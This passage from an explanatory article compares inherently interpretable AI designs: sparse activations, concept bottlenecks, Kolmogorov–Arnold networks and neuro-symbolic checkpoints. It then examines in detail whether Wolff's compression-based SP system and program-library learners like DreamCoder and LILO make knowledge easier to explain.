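Developers can also limit how many neurons are active at once without constraining the weights. Barez and colleagues describe an early version, softmax linear units, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share. Two neurons with inputs of 4 and 1 get outputs of 3.81 and 0.05. But a later rescaling step can amplify the weaker output again, and the network still stored mixtures of features in weakly active neurons.

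A strict limit on the number of active neurons closes this loophole. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. At each token, the model keeps the values of only the eight most active neurons in a layer and sets the rest to exactly zero. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to judge whether the neuron would be active in new passages. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well (guessing would give 50%). The main drawback here was width, since the dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons.

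Since the real units of this model are known, Korznikov and colleagues could check whether dictionary methods find them. They gave a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder the correct numbers of total and active entries. On average, the closest entry had a cosine similarity to the real neuron's output direction of 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. These correspond to angles of about 62° and 45°, where a perfect match would be 0°. This is a serious result for sparse autoencoders, because researchers will rarely know the correct numbers of entries for an ordinary model.

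They also trained a narrower, dense MLP layer to imitate a sparse one. They found that each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons, which is superposition in a model of real text. But the dense layer had to copy a layer with many more neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much superposition ordinary training produces.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first predicts concepts chosen by people, and a simple final step computes the answer from them. A bank's model might predict "has a steady income" and "has missed payments", then add the two using fixed weights. A person can read the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

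The trouble is that a concept's value can carry information its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that "reliable payer" is 0.90 for good payers in one district and 0.95 for good payers in another. Anyone would read both as "yes". But if the final step is

score = 20 × (reliable payer) − 18.5

the first group gets −0.5 and a refusal, while the second gets 0.5 and a loan. The district decides the outcome although no concept mentions it. Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the final step on the correct concept labels instead of the network's predictions, so that it couldn't learn to use such differences.

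Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the start-up Guide Labs. They inserted a concept module between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The output step is linear, so each possible token's score splits in the same way. A score of 4.5, for example, might include 3.0 from named concepts, 1.0 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing a concept at this step changes the score by exactly the amount attributed to it.

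The three parts would add up to h even if every concept had the wrong name, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Whether the names are right depends on the training. Madsen and colleagues built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 concepts, and they penalised the model for predicting the wrong ones. They also randomly dropped the remainder during training so that the model would rely on it less. According to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, the model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones, so three-quarters of its concepts have no name.

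Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. In smaller models covering a thousandfold range of computing, the performance lost by adding concepts didn't grow with scale, and Guide Labs' own measures of interpretability improved. This is good evidence that a model can have a bottleneck without losing much performance. But the ordinary layers before the bottleneck still determine which concepts are active, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the whole model.

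### Learned curves instead of weights

In place of weights and a fixed function such as ReLU, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns a separate curve for each connection, and its nodes only add:

y = ψ1(v1) + ψ2(v2) + … + ψd(vd)

Each ψ is a smooth curve made of short pieces, and training adjusts its shape. Exclusive-or, which took two hidden neurons in networks A and B, needs only one hidden node here. The curves ψ1(v) = v and ψ2(v) = −v give x1 − x2, and a final curve |v| turns this into the answer.

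Multiplication is less obvious, because nodes can't multiply, but two layers are enough:

a = x1 + x2
b = x1² + x2²
y = a²/2 − b/2 = x1·x2

A person can plot each curve and recognise it as a straight line or a parabola, or use symbolic regression to find its formula. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have rediscovered physical equations this way. The design is named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone would recognise the curves.

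It also doesn't limit how many curves there are to read. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million curves, and someone would still have to work out what their sums mean. According to Barez and colleagues, these networks take more resources to train than standard MLPs, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

### Symbols in the middle

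In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network turns raw input, such as a photograph or a message, into symbols, and a reasoner applies explicit rules to them. This design leaves perception to the network, whereas the SP system is meant to store all knowledge as symbolic patterns.

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) proposes that such systems have several checkpoints within a single inference. People must be able to understand the intermediate result at each checkpoint without extra tools, and everything downstream must depend on that result, so that changing it changes what follows. In Yang's example, a customer-service agent handles refunds, and a company could inspect the amount before the agent pays it.

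Suppose a customer sends a photograph of an $80 lamp, and the checkpoints look like this:

| Step | Result | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the item | damaged | network |
| Days since delivery | 12 | database |
| Rule | damaged within 30 days: refund the full price | reasoner |
| Refund | $80 | reasoner |

If the refund comes out as $800, an auditor can find the step that went wrong and stop the payment. A single checkpoint at the end would show only the wrong amount. But if the lamp is intact and the network has mistaken a shadow for a crack, every later step is correct, and the table doesn't show why the first one is wrong. To find out, someone would have to examine the network with the same methods they would use on any other network.

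Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) recognised this limit in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*. A reasoner can explain what follows from the features a network detects, but not why the network detected them. They described a captioning network trained on so many images of old people on park benches that it labels anyone near a bench "senior". They proposed extracting the symbolic rules from the network itself to reveal such biases, but had no results yet.

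Checkpoints have an advantage over a language model's written reasoning, because the reasoner can use only the checkpoint's symbols, whereas a language model can write one thing and compute another. Discrete symbols also limit leakage. A checkpoint with 20 yes-or-no entries can pass on at most 20 bits, while a concept with a continuous value can carry extra information in its decimal places.

Yang opposes making the whole network readable, arguing that giving each direction only one meaning would drastically reduce the number of concepts the network can represent. The activation-sparse model is some evidence against this, because extra width made up for the loss, though only for children's stories. Yang reports no experiments and concedes that most existing neuro-symbolic systems use a small network for a narrow task. A general system would need symbols for every subject a language model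 can discuss. The Cyc project began building such a collection of symbols by hand in the 1980s but never reached that scope.

### What each design makes readable

| Design | What becomes readable | Main cost | Largest system described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | the whole model | needs inputs that already have meaning | three rules, as accurate as COMPAS |
| Sparse weights | small circuits and some single weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing | tens of millions of nonzero weights |
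| Sparse activations | most neurons | eight times as many neurons | five layers, about 21 million MLP weights |
| Concept bottleneck | the last step before the output | labelling the training text; somewhat lower scores | 8 billion parameters |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network | the curve on each connection | slower training | not convincingly shown at language-model scale |
| Neuro-symbolic system | the symbols and the reasoning from them | building symbols and rules for each subject | mostly small networks with one task |

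Only the concept bottleneck has been scaled to billions of parameters, and it left most of the network unchanged to do so, since its concept module contains 4% of the parameters. Weight sparsity affects much more of the computation, but training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. At that rate, a sparse equivalent of a model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

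Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a sparse model only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and bridging it to a leading dense model. Developers would then have to show that the bridges carry over everything that matters to that behaviour, which is much harder to check for deception than for closing quotation marks.

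## Would knowledge stored as compressed symbols be easier to explain?

J. Gerard Wolff proposes an alternative to neural networks called the SP system, which has been under development since about 1987. It stores all its knowledge as rows of symbols that a person can print out and read, and it learns by compressing the information it receives. SP stands for simplicity and power, because compression should make information simpler while keeping its power to describe things. In *The SP Theory of Intelligence*, Wolff (2015) lists transparency among the system's advantages over other approaches to AI.

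### Symbols, patterns and codes

A symbol in this system is a mark that either matches another symbol or doesn't. Unlike the plus sign in arithmetic, it has no built-in meaning, and it gets one only from the other symbols it appears with. A pattern is a row of symbols. Patterns are the only form of knowledge in the system, whether they represent a word, a rule of grammar or a class of plants. Wolff (2021), in *Transparency and granularity in the SP Theory of Intelligence*, gives this example:

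N 4 f o r t u n e #N

The symbols N and #N mark the start and end of the pattern and classify it as a noun. The symbol 4 distinguishes it from other nouns.

The system compresses information by finding patterns that match and merging them into one. Merging alone would lose track of where the copies were, so a technique called chunking with codes leaves a short code in each place and keeps the full pattern in a dictionary. In Wolff's example, the code w62 stands for INFORMATION. If a text contains that word 50 times, the saving is large:

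without the code: 50 × 11 = 550 characters
with the code: 50 × 3 + (3 + 11) = 164 characters

The dictionary entry takes up 14 characters and each use of the code saves 8, so two copies are enough to save space overall. Replacing a three-letter word such as "the" with a three-character code would save nothing, however often it appears. Compression therefore saves the most space on patterns that are long or frequent.

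### How the system parses a sentence

To interpret new input, the system uses multiple alignment, which Wolff adapted from a method for comparing DNA sequences. One of Wolff's examples is the sentence "fortune favours the brave", which the system receives as 22 letters without spaces. It does the following:

1. It compares the sentence with every stored pattern, allowing for gaps and partial matches.
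2. It scores each match by the number of bits it would save.
3. It keeps the best matches, called alignments, and treats each one as if it were a single pattern.
4. It compares these with the sentence, the stored patterns and each other, and repeats the process until it finds no more good matches.

The score, which Wolff (2013), in *The SP theory of intelligence*, calls the compression difference, is

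bits in the matched input − bits in the code

The code consists of the identifying symbols, such as N and 4, that don't match anything else in the alignment. In the real system, frequent symbols take fewer bits. If every symbol took 5 bits, the four words would score like this:

| Stored pattern | Letters matched | Code | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| N 4 f o r t u n e #N | 7 | N 4 #N | 35 − 15 = 20 |
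| Vr 6 f a v o u r #Vr | 6 | Vr 6 #Vr | 30 − 15 = 15 |
| N 5 b r a v e #N | 5 | N 5 #N | 25 − 15 = 10 |
| D 8 t h e #D | 3 | D 8 #D | 15 − 15 = 0 |

Recognising "the" saves nothing by itself. It becomes useful in combination with patterns for grammar, such as NP 1 D #D N #N #NP, which makes a noun phrase out of a determiner and a noun. Another pattern adds the "s" to "favour", and another makes a sentence out of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The best alignment links the sentence to nine stored patterns, and its code is

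S 0 2 4 3 7 6 1 8 5 #S

These 11 symbols replace 22 letters, which saves 55 bits. With only the four word patterns, the code would need 13 symbols, including one for the leftover "s". The grammar saves two more symbols because it specifies where the nouns and verbs go, so the code doesn't have to mark them.

The system also gives each interpretation a probability of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, including any unmatched input. With 5 bits per symbol, the full parse takes 55 bits and the four words alone take 65, so the full parse is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable.

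### Wolff's three grounds for transparency

Wolff's first ground is the audit trail. For every alignment, the computer model records the two structures it joined, the result, the compression score and the probabilities. It does this for dead ends as well as for the alignments that lead to the answer. A simplified trail for "the brave" could look like this:

| Alignment | Made by joining |
|---|---|
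| A1 | the sentence and D 8 t h e #D |
| A2 | the sentence and N 5 b r a v e #N |
| A3 | A1 and NP 1 D #D N #N #NP |
| A4 | A3 and A2 |

The SP audit trail is a record of the computation itself, so it is faithful by design and needs no replacement model or error terms, unlike the attribution graphs that researchers draw for language models. This is an advantage, but faithfulness alone doesn't make the computation easy to explain, since a list of every operation in a neural network is faithful too. People also need to understand what the trail refers to.

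One of the other two grounds is that the system's knowledge comes in discrete units, which Wolff compares to the "chunks" psychologists use to describe human memory. The other is that the system organises these units in familiar ways, such as dividing a car into an engine, wheels and body, or a class of things into subclasses.

In one example, the model receives a few features of an unknown plant, including a hairy stem, yellow petals and a meadow habitat. The best alignment identifies it as a meadow buttercup and links that species to patterns for its genus, family, order and so on. The alignment also contains the symbol "poisonous", which wasn't in the input. Anyone can see that this symbol comes from the pattern for the buttercup family and can check or correct that pattern, whereas a neural network has no single entry like this to correct.

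### Wolff's case against deep networks

Wolff (2020), in *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may solve them*, argues that deep networks make errors no person would make. One network labelled a banana as a toaster after someone put a sticker of a psychedelic toaster next to it. Others labelled images that look like noise to people as a guitar or a penguin, with near-certain confidence. Wolff blames these errors on the networks' lack of focus on compression and on a basic design that is only a guess at how real nervous systems work. Wolff thinks the SP system is very unlikely to make such mistakes.

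The evidence for that is indirect. The SP model copes well with misspellings. It still parsed "two kittens play" correctly when the input had a missing letter, a wrong letter and an extra one. But it handles only one-dimensional patterns, so it can't take a picture of the banana as input. Wolff suggests using existing techniques at first to pick out edges, colours and speech sounds. If those techniques included a neural network, that step would be as hard to explain as it is in other neuro-symbolic systems.

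Wolff also argues that deep networks are weak at language because they have no place for syntactic structure. That argument dates from the year GPT-3 was released, and language models have improved greatly since then. Arora and colleagues also found a circuit of about 200 neurons used for choosing between singular and plural verbs, which shows that a network can represent some syntax without anyone building in a place for it. Wolff's complaint about opacity is still more convincing, because reading that circuit takes far more work than reading a stored rule.

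SP-Neural, Wolff's tentative proposal for how a brain might implement the system, would give each symbol its own neuron or small cluster of neurons. That is even more localised than the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, which seem to give access to facts stored elsewhere.

### What the system has learned

The system can also learn patterns by itself. Suppose it has stored "thatboyruns" and then receives "thatgirlruns". Aligning the two gives four candidate words, "that", "boy", "girl" and "runs", and a fifth pattern that records their order and allows either "boy" or "girl" in the middle. In practice, Wolff explains, the program also creates many patterns that are clearly wrong. It sorts them out by looking for the set of patterns, or grammar, with the smallest total

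G + E

where G is the size of the grammar in bits and E is the size of the input encoded with it. This is description length again.

The best result on natural language came from Wolff's earlier program MK10. In 1977 it divided a 10,000-letter sample from a children's reading book into words, although Wolff had removed all the spaces and punctuation. It made mistakes but did much better than chance. Another early program, SNPR, learned plausible grammars from an artificial language resembling English, and the SP model has done the same. One learning run that Wolff plots used just eight sentences.

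The 2013 overview acknowledges that the model can't learn intermediate levels of grammar, such as phrases and clauses, or dependencies that skip over other words, such as the one between "winds" and "are" in "winds from the West are strong". The 2021 chapter still reports unsolved problems with learning, and says that this is why Wolff supplied the patterns for most of its examples by hand, including the grammar for "fortune favours the brave" and the facts about buttercups. The examples therefore show that people can follow how the system uses readable knowledge, but not that it can learn such knowledge on a useful scale.

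The chapter compares the SP system with deep networks in principle, but gives no scores for the two on the same task. The case for SP rests largely on demonstrations by its inventor, Wolff, who also did most of the SP research the chapter cites. He attributes this partly to the time radical ideas take to gain acceptance, and partly to the nearly seven years he spent campaigning about climate change and his decision to avoid flying, which ruled out many conferences.

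### Libraries of reusable program parts

Other researchers have tested a similar idea on computer programs. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that writes programs to solve small tasks and builds a library of parts that its solutions have in common. It alternates between three activities:

- It searches for programs that solve the tasks, using its current library.
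- It rewrites the solutions to expose shared parts, and adds a part to the library if that reduces the total length of the library and the solutions. This total corresponds to Wolff's G + E.
- It invents practice tasks from the library and uses them, along with solved tasks, to train a neural network that guides the next search.

In one case, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort the whole list. The sorting program needs five function calls with the learned library, and DreamCoder found it in under 10 minutes. The same program needs 32 calls if it uses only the original functions, and finding it by trying every possibility would take more than 10⁷² years.

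| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| 108 text-editing problems from a competition | 3.7% solved before learning, 79.6% after |
| 60 physical laws and mathematical identities | 93% learned after eight rounds |
| 20 basic programming exercises | all solved, in about five days on 64 processors |

For the physical laws, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general operations on lists. It first built vector operations, then a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electric force. Ellis and colleagues found routines for polygons, circles and spirals in a library for drawing. Versions of the system that stored whole solutions without compressing them solved fewer new tasks.

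This is good evidence, independent of Wolff, that compression can produce units that people recognise. However, people had designed the tasks around ideas such as polygons and physical laws, which made such units more likely. DreamCoder also relies on a neural network to find its solutions quickly, but people can check a finished program without understanding that network.

Some later systems ask a language model to write reusable functions instead of choosing functions by how much they compress existing solutions. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, studied two such systems for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE. Both were reported to be more accurate, but they hardly ever reused the functions in their libraries. The gains seem to have come mainly from the systems correcting their own errors and comparing several answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025)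 tested LEGO-Prover with a variety of language models and found no direct reuse. It also found evidence that the library wasn't useful even as a reference. These results don't count against DreamCoder, but they show that a library can look like organised knowledge without contributing to a system's results.

### Would the symbols be clear without their names?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by Melanie Mitchell, quotes his objection that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question". *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes him at greater length, including his test of renaming the part G0034 and seeing whether anyone is still convinced that it understands something.

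Wolff's system passes this test in one respect. Its calculations depend only on which symbols match, and Wolff says the names in published examples are only memory aids. If someone changed every N to G0034, the system would produce the same parse. A reader could also work out what G0034 meant, because the patterns it labels contain words such as "fortune" and "brave".

The buttercup example does much worse because its symbols, such as "poisonous" and "photosynthesises", are meaningful to people only because they already know the words. If someone replaced all the symbols with arbitrary codes, the alignment would still show that G0034 follows from G0017, but nobody could tell that the plant was dangerous. So part of the example's clarity comes from the words Wolff chose for the input.

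Learned patterns don't come with names. The system labels the class containing "boy" and "girl" with something like C, and a person has to decide whether C means nouns, people or children. Researchers face the same problem when they label neurons or dictionary entries. With a symbolic class, they can see every member, but the right name could still be hard to find if there are thousands.

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, tested how much names help when the reader is a language model. They say that DreamCoder's libraries are not necessarily interpretable, because reading them takes expertise in the subject and in lambda calculus, a technical notation. Their system, LILO, finds shared parts by compression, then has a language model name and describe each one. For example, it renamed fn_42, a choice between the letters a, e, i, o and u, to vowel_regex. The table shows the average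 share of test tasks that Codex, an older OpenAI model, solved with and without the library.

| Codex was given | String editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Library functions without names | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Library functions with names and descriptions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |

Codex did worse in all three areas when it was given unnamed functions. Naming the functions recovered some of the loss in two areas, but Codex still did no better than without the library. When Grand and colleagues added a systematic search over possible programs, the version with a library had a clear advantage only in drawing, at 49.0% against 37.8%. Its drawing results also varied widely between runs. People may read such functions differently, but the experiment shows that a unit can be good for compression and still be hard for a reader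 to use.

Names can also be wrong. In the drawing library, the language model described a function as doubling a length that stays constant. Someone who read only the description would misunderstand the program, even though the correct code was available.

### Does compression find the units people use?

Wolff believes that thorough compression reveals the structures people find natural, such as words, objects and classes. Wolff says ZIP files and similar formats don't reveal them because their designers wanted programs that ran fast on weak computers. The SP system's own compressed code is no easier to read. Nobody could recognise "fortune favours the brave" in S 0 2 4 3 7 6 1 8 5 #S. The readable part is the dictionary of patterns, so Wolff's claim depends on whether compression produces entries that make sense to people.

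Balogh (2026), in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, offers some support. In the 1970s, Roger Schank proposed from intuition that a small set of basic actions, such as transferring possession or moving something, underlies the meaning of all sentences about events. Balogh started with four general operations for changing facts and used compression to select more specific ones. For example, "John gave Mary the book" removes the fact that John has the book and adds the fact that Mary has it. An operation specific to changes of possession takes 5 units to store and saves 1 unit per use, and the data contained 110 such events. The selected operations included close matches for four of Schank's actions.

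But the relation "has" was already in the input, and the program formed special operations by grouping events according to such relations. Compression therefore showed which of the given relations were worth a separate operation, but it did not have to discover the idea of possession. The four starting operations can already express any change of facts, which makes it less impressive that the learned operations covered every event in a collection of everyday situations, compared with 10% for Schank's.

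The evidence from a direct comparison with people is more mixed. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to build geometric patterns from simple shapes and let them save any intermediate shape to reuse later. The researchers compared the saved shapes with those chosen by a program that compressed past solutions. In the first experiment, each pattern extended an earlier one, and the shapes people saved most often were about as useful for the whole series as the program's. In the second, every group of four patterns shared a hidden part, and people's choices were clearly more useful.

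The program falls behind because it scores parts only on how useful they have been so far, while people seem to anticipate what will be useful. A part's score is its size times the number of solutions that contain it. Suppose the first solution contains a part of size 5 that never appears again and a part of size 3 that all four patterns share. After one pattern, the scores are 5 and 3, so the program ranks the wrong part higher. Only after more patterns does the shared part overtake it, reaching 12 after all four while the other stays at 5.

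Hernandez Cano and colleagues didn't build a program that predicts future tasks, so they haven't shown that people do exactly this. They also pooled the choices of many participants, which removes individual mistakes. Wolff expects that patterns that compress one body of information will also compress later information with a similar structure. The first experiment fits that expectation, but the second shows that it can fail when the learner has seen too little to know which structure will return.

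Compression can also miss an intuitive part even when there is plenty of data. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) warns that it may reject a part people would find more natural and general if another part shortens the existing solutions more. The best parts are also hard to find. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that finding even one part that saves the most is NP-complete in a very simple setting, so practical systems have to settle for good parts that may not be the best.

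### An audit trail with millions of patterns

Wolff acknowledges that the SP model has worked mainly with small data sets, but expects it to scale because internet search engines already match patterns quickly in huge volumes of data. By Wolff's estimate, learning on an ordinary computer takes time proportional to the square of the number of input patterns. Going from eight sentences to a million would then multiply the time by about 16 billion. With enough processors working in parallel, the time might grow only in proportion to the number of sentences, so the same increase would multiply it by 125,000.

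Search engines could speed up the system, but they wouldn't shorten its records. The part of the trail that leads to the answer may stay manageable, since its length depends on how many patterns the answer uses, not how many are stored. Linking "fortune favours the brave" to nine patterns takes at least nine joins. At the same rate, a 1,000-word text would take at least 2,250 joins, which is long but possible to check in places.

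It is harder to explain why the system chose one interpretation over the others. With a million stored patterns, the first step alone requires a million comparisons, which would take a person more than 11 days without a break at one second each. A short list of the closest alternatives would often be enough, but the scores on that list depend on how frequent each pattern is, and therefore on everything the system has learned.

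The store of patterns would also be enormous, because a system with as much knowledge as a large language model would need millions of entries for incompressible facts alone. People could search these patterns much more easily than a network's weights. For example, an auditor could look for every pattern that contains the symbol for ethnicity. But that search wouldn't find a learned pattern that links certain postcodes to refused loans. The auditor would have to know to look for those postcodes.
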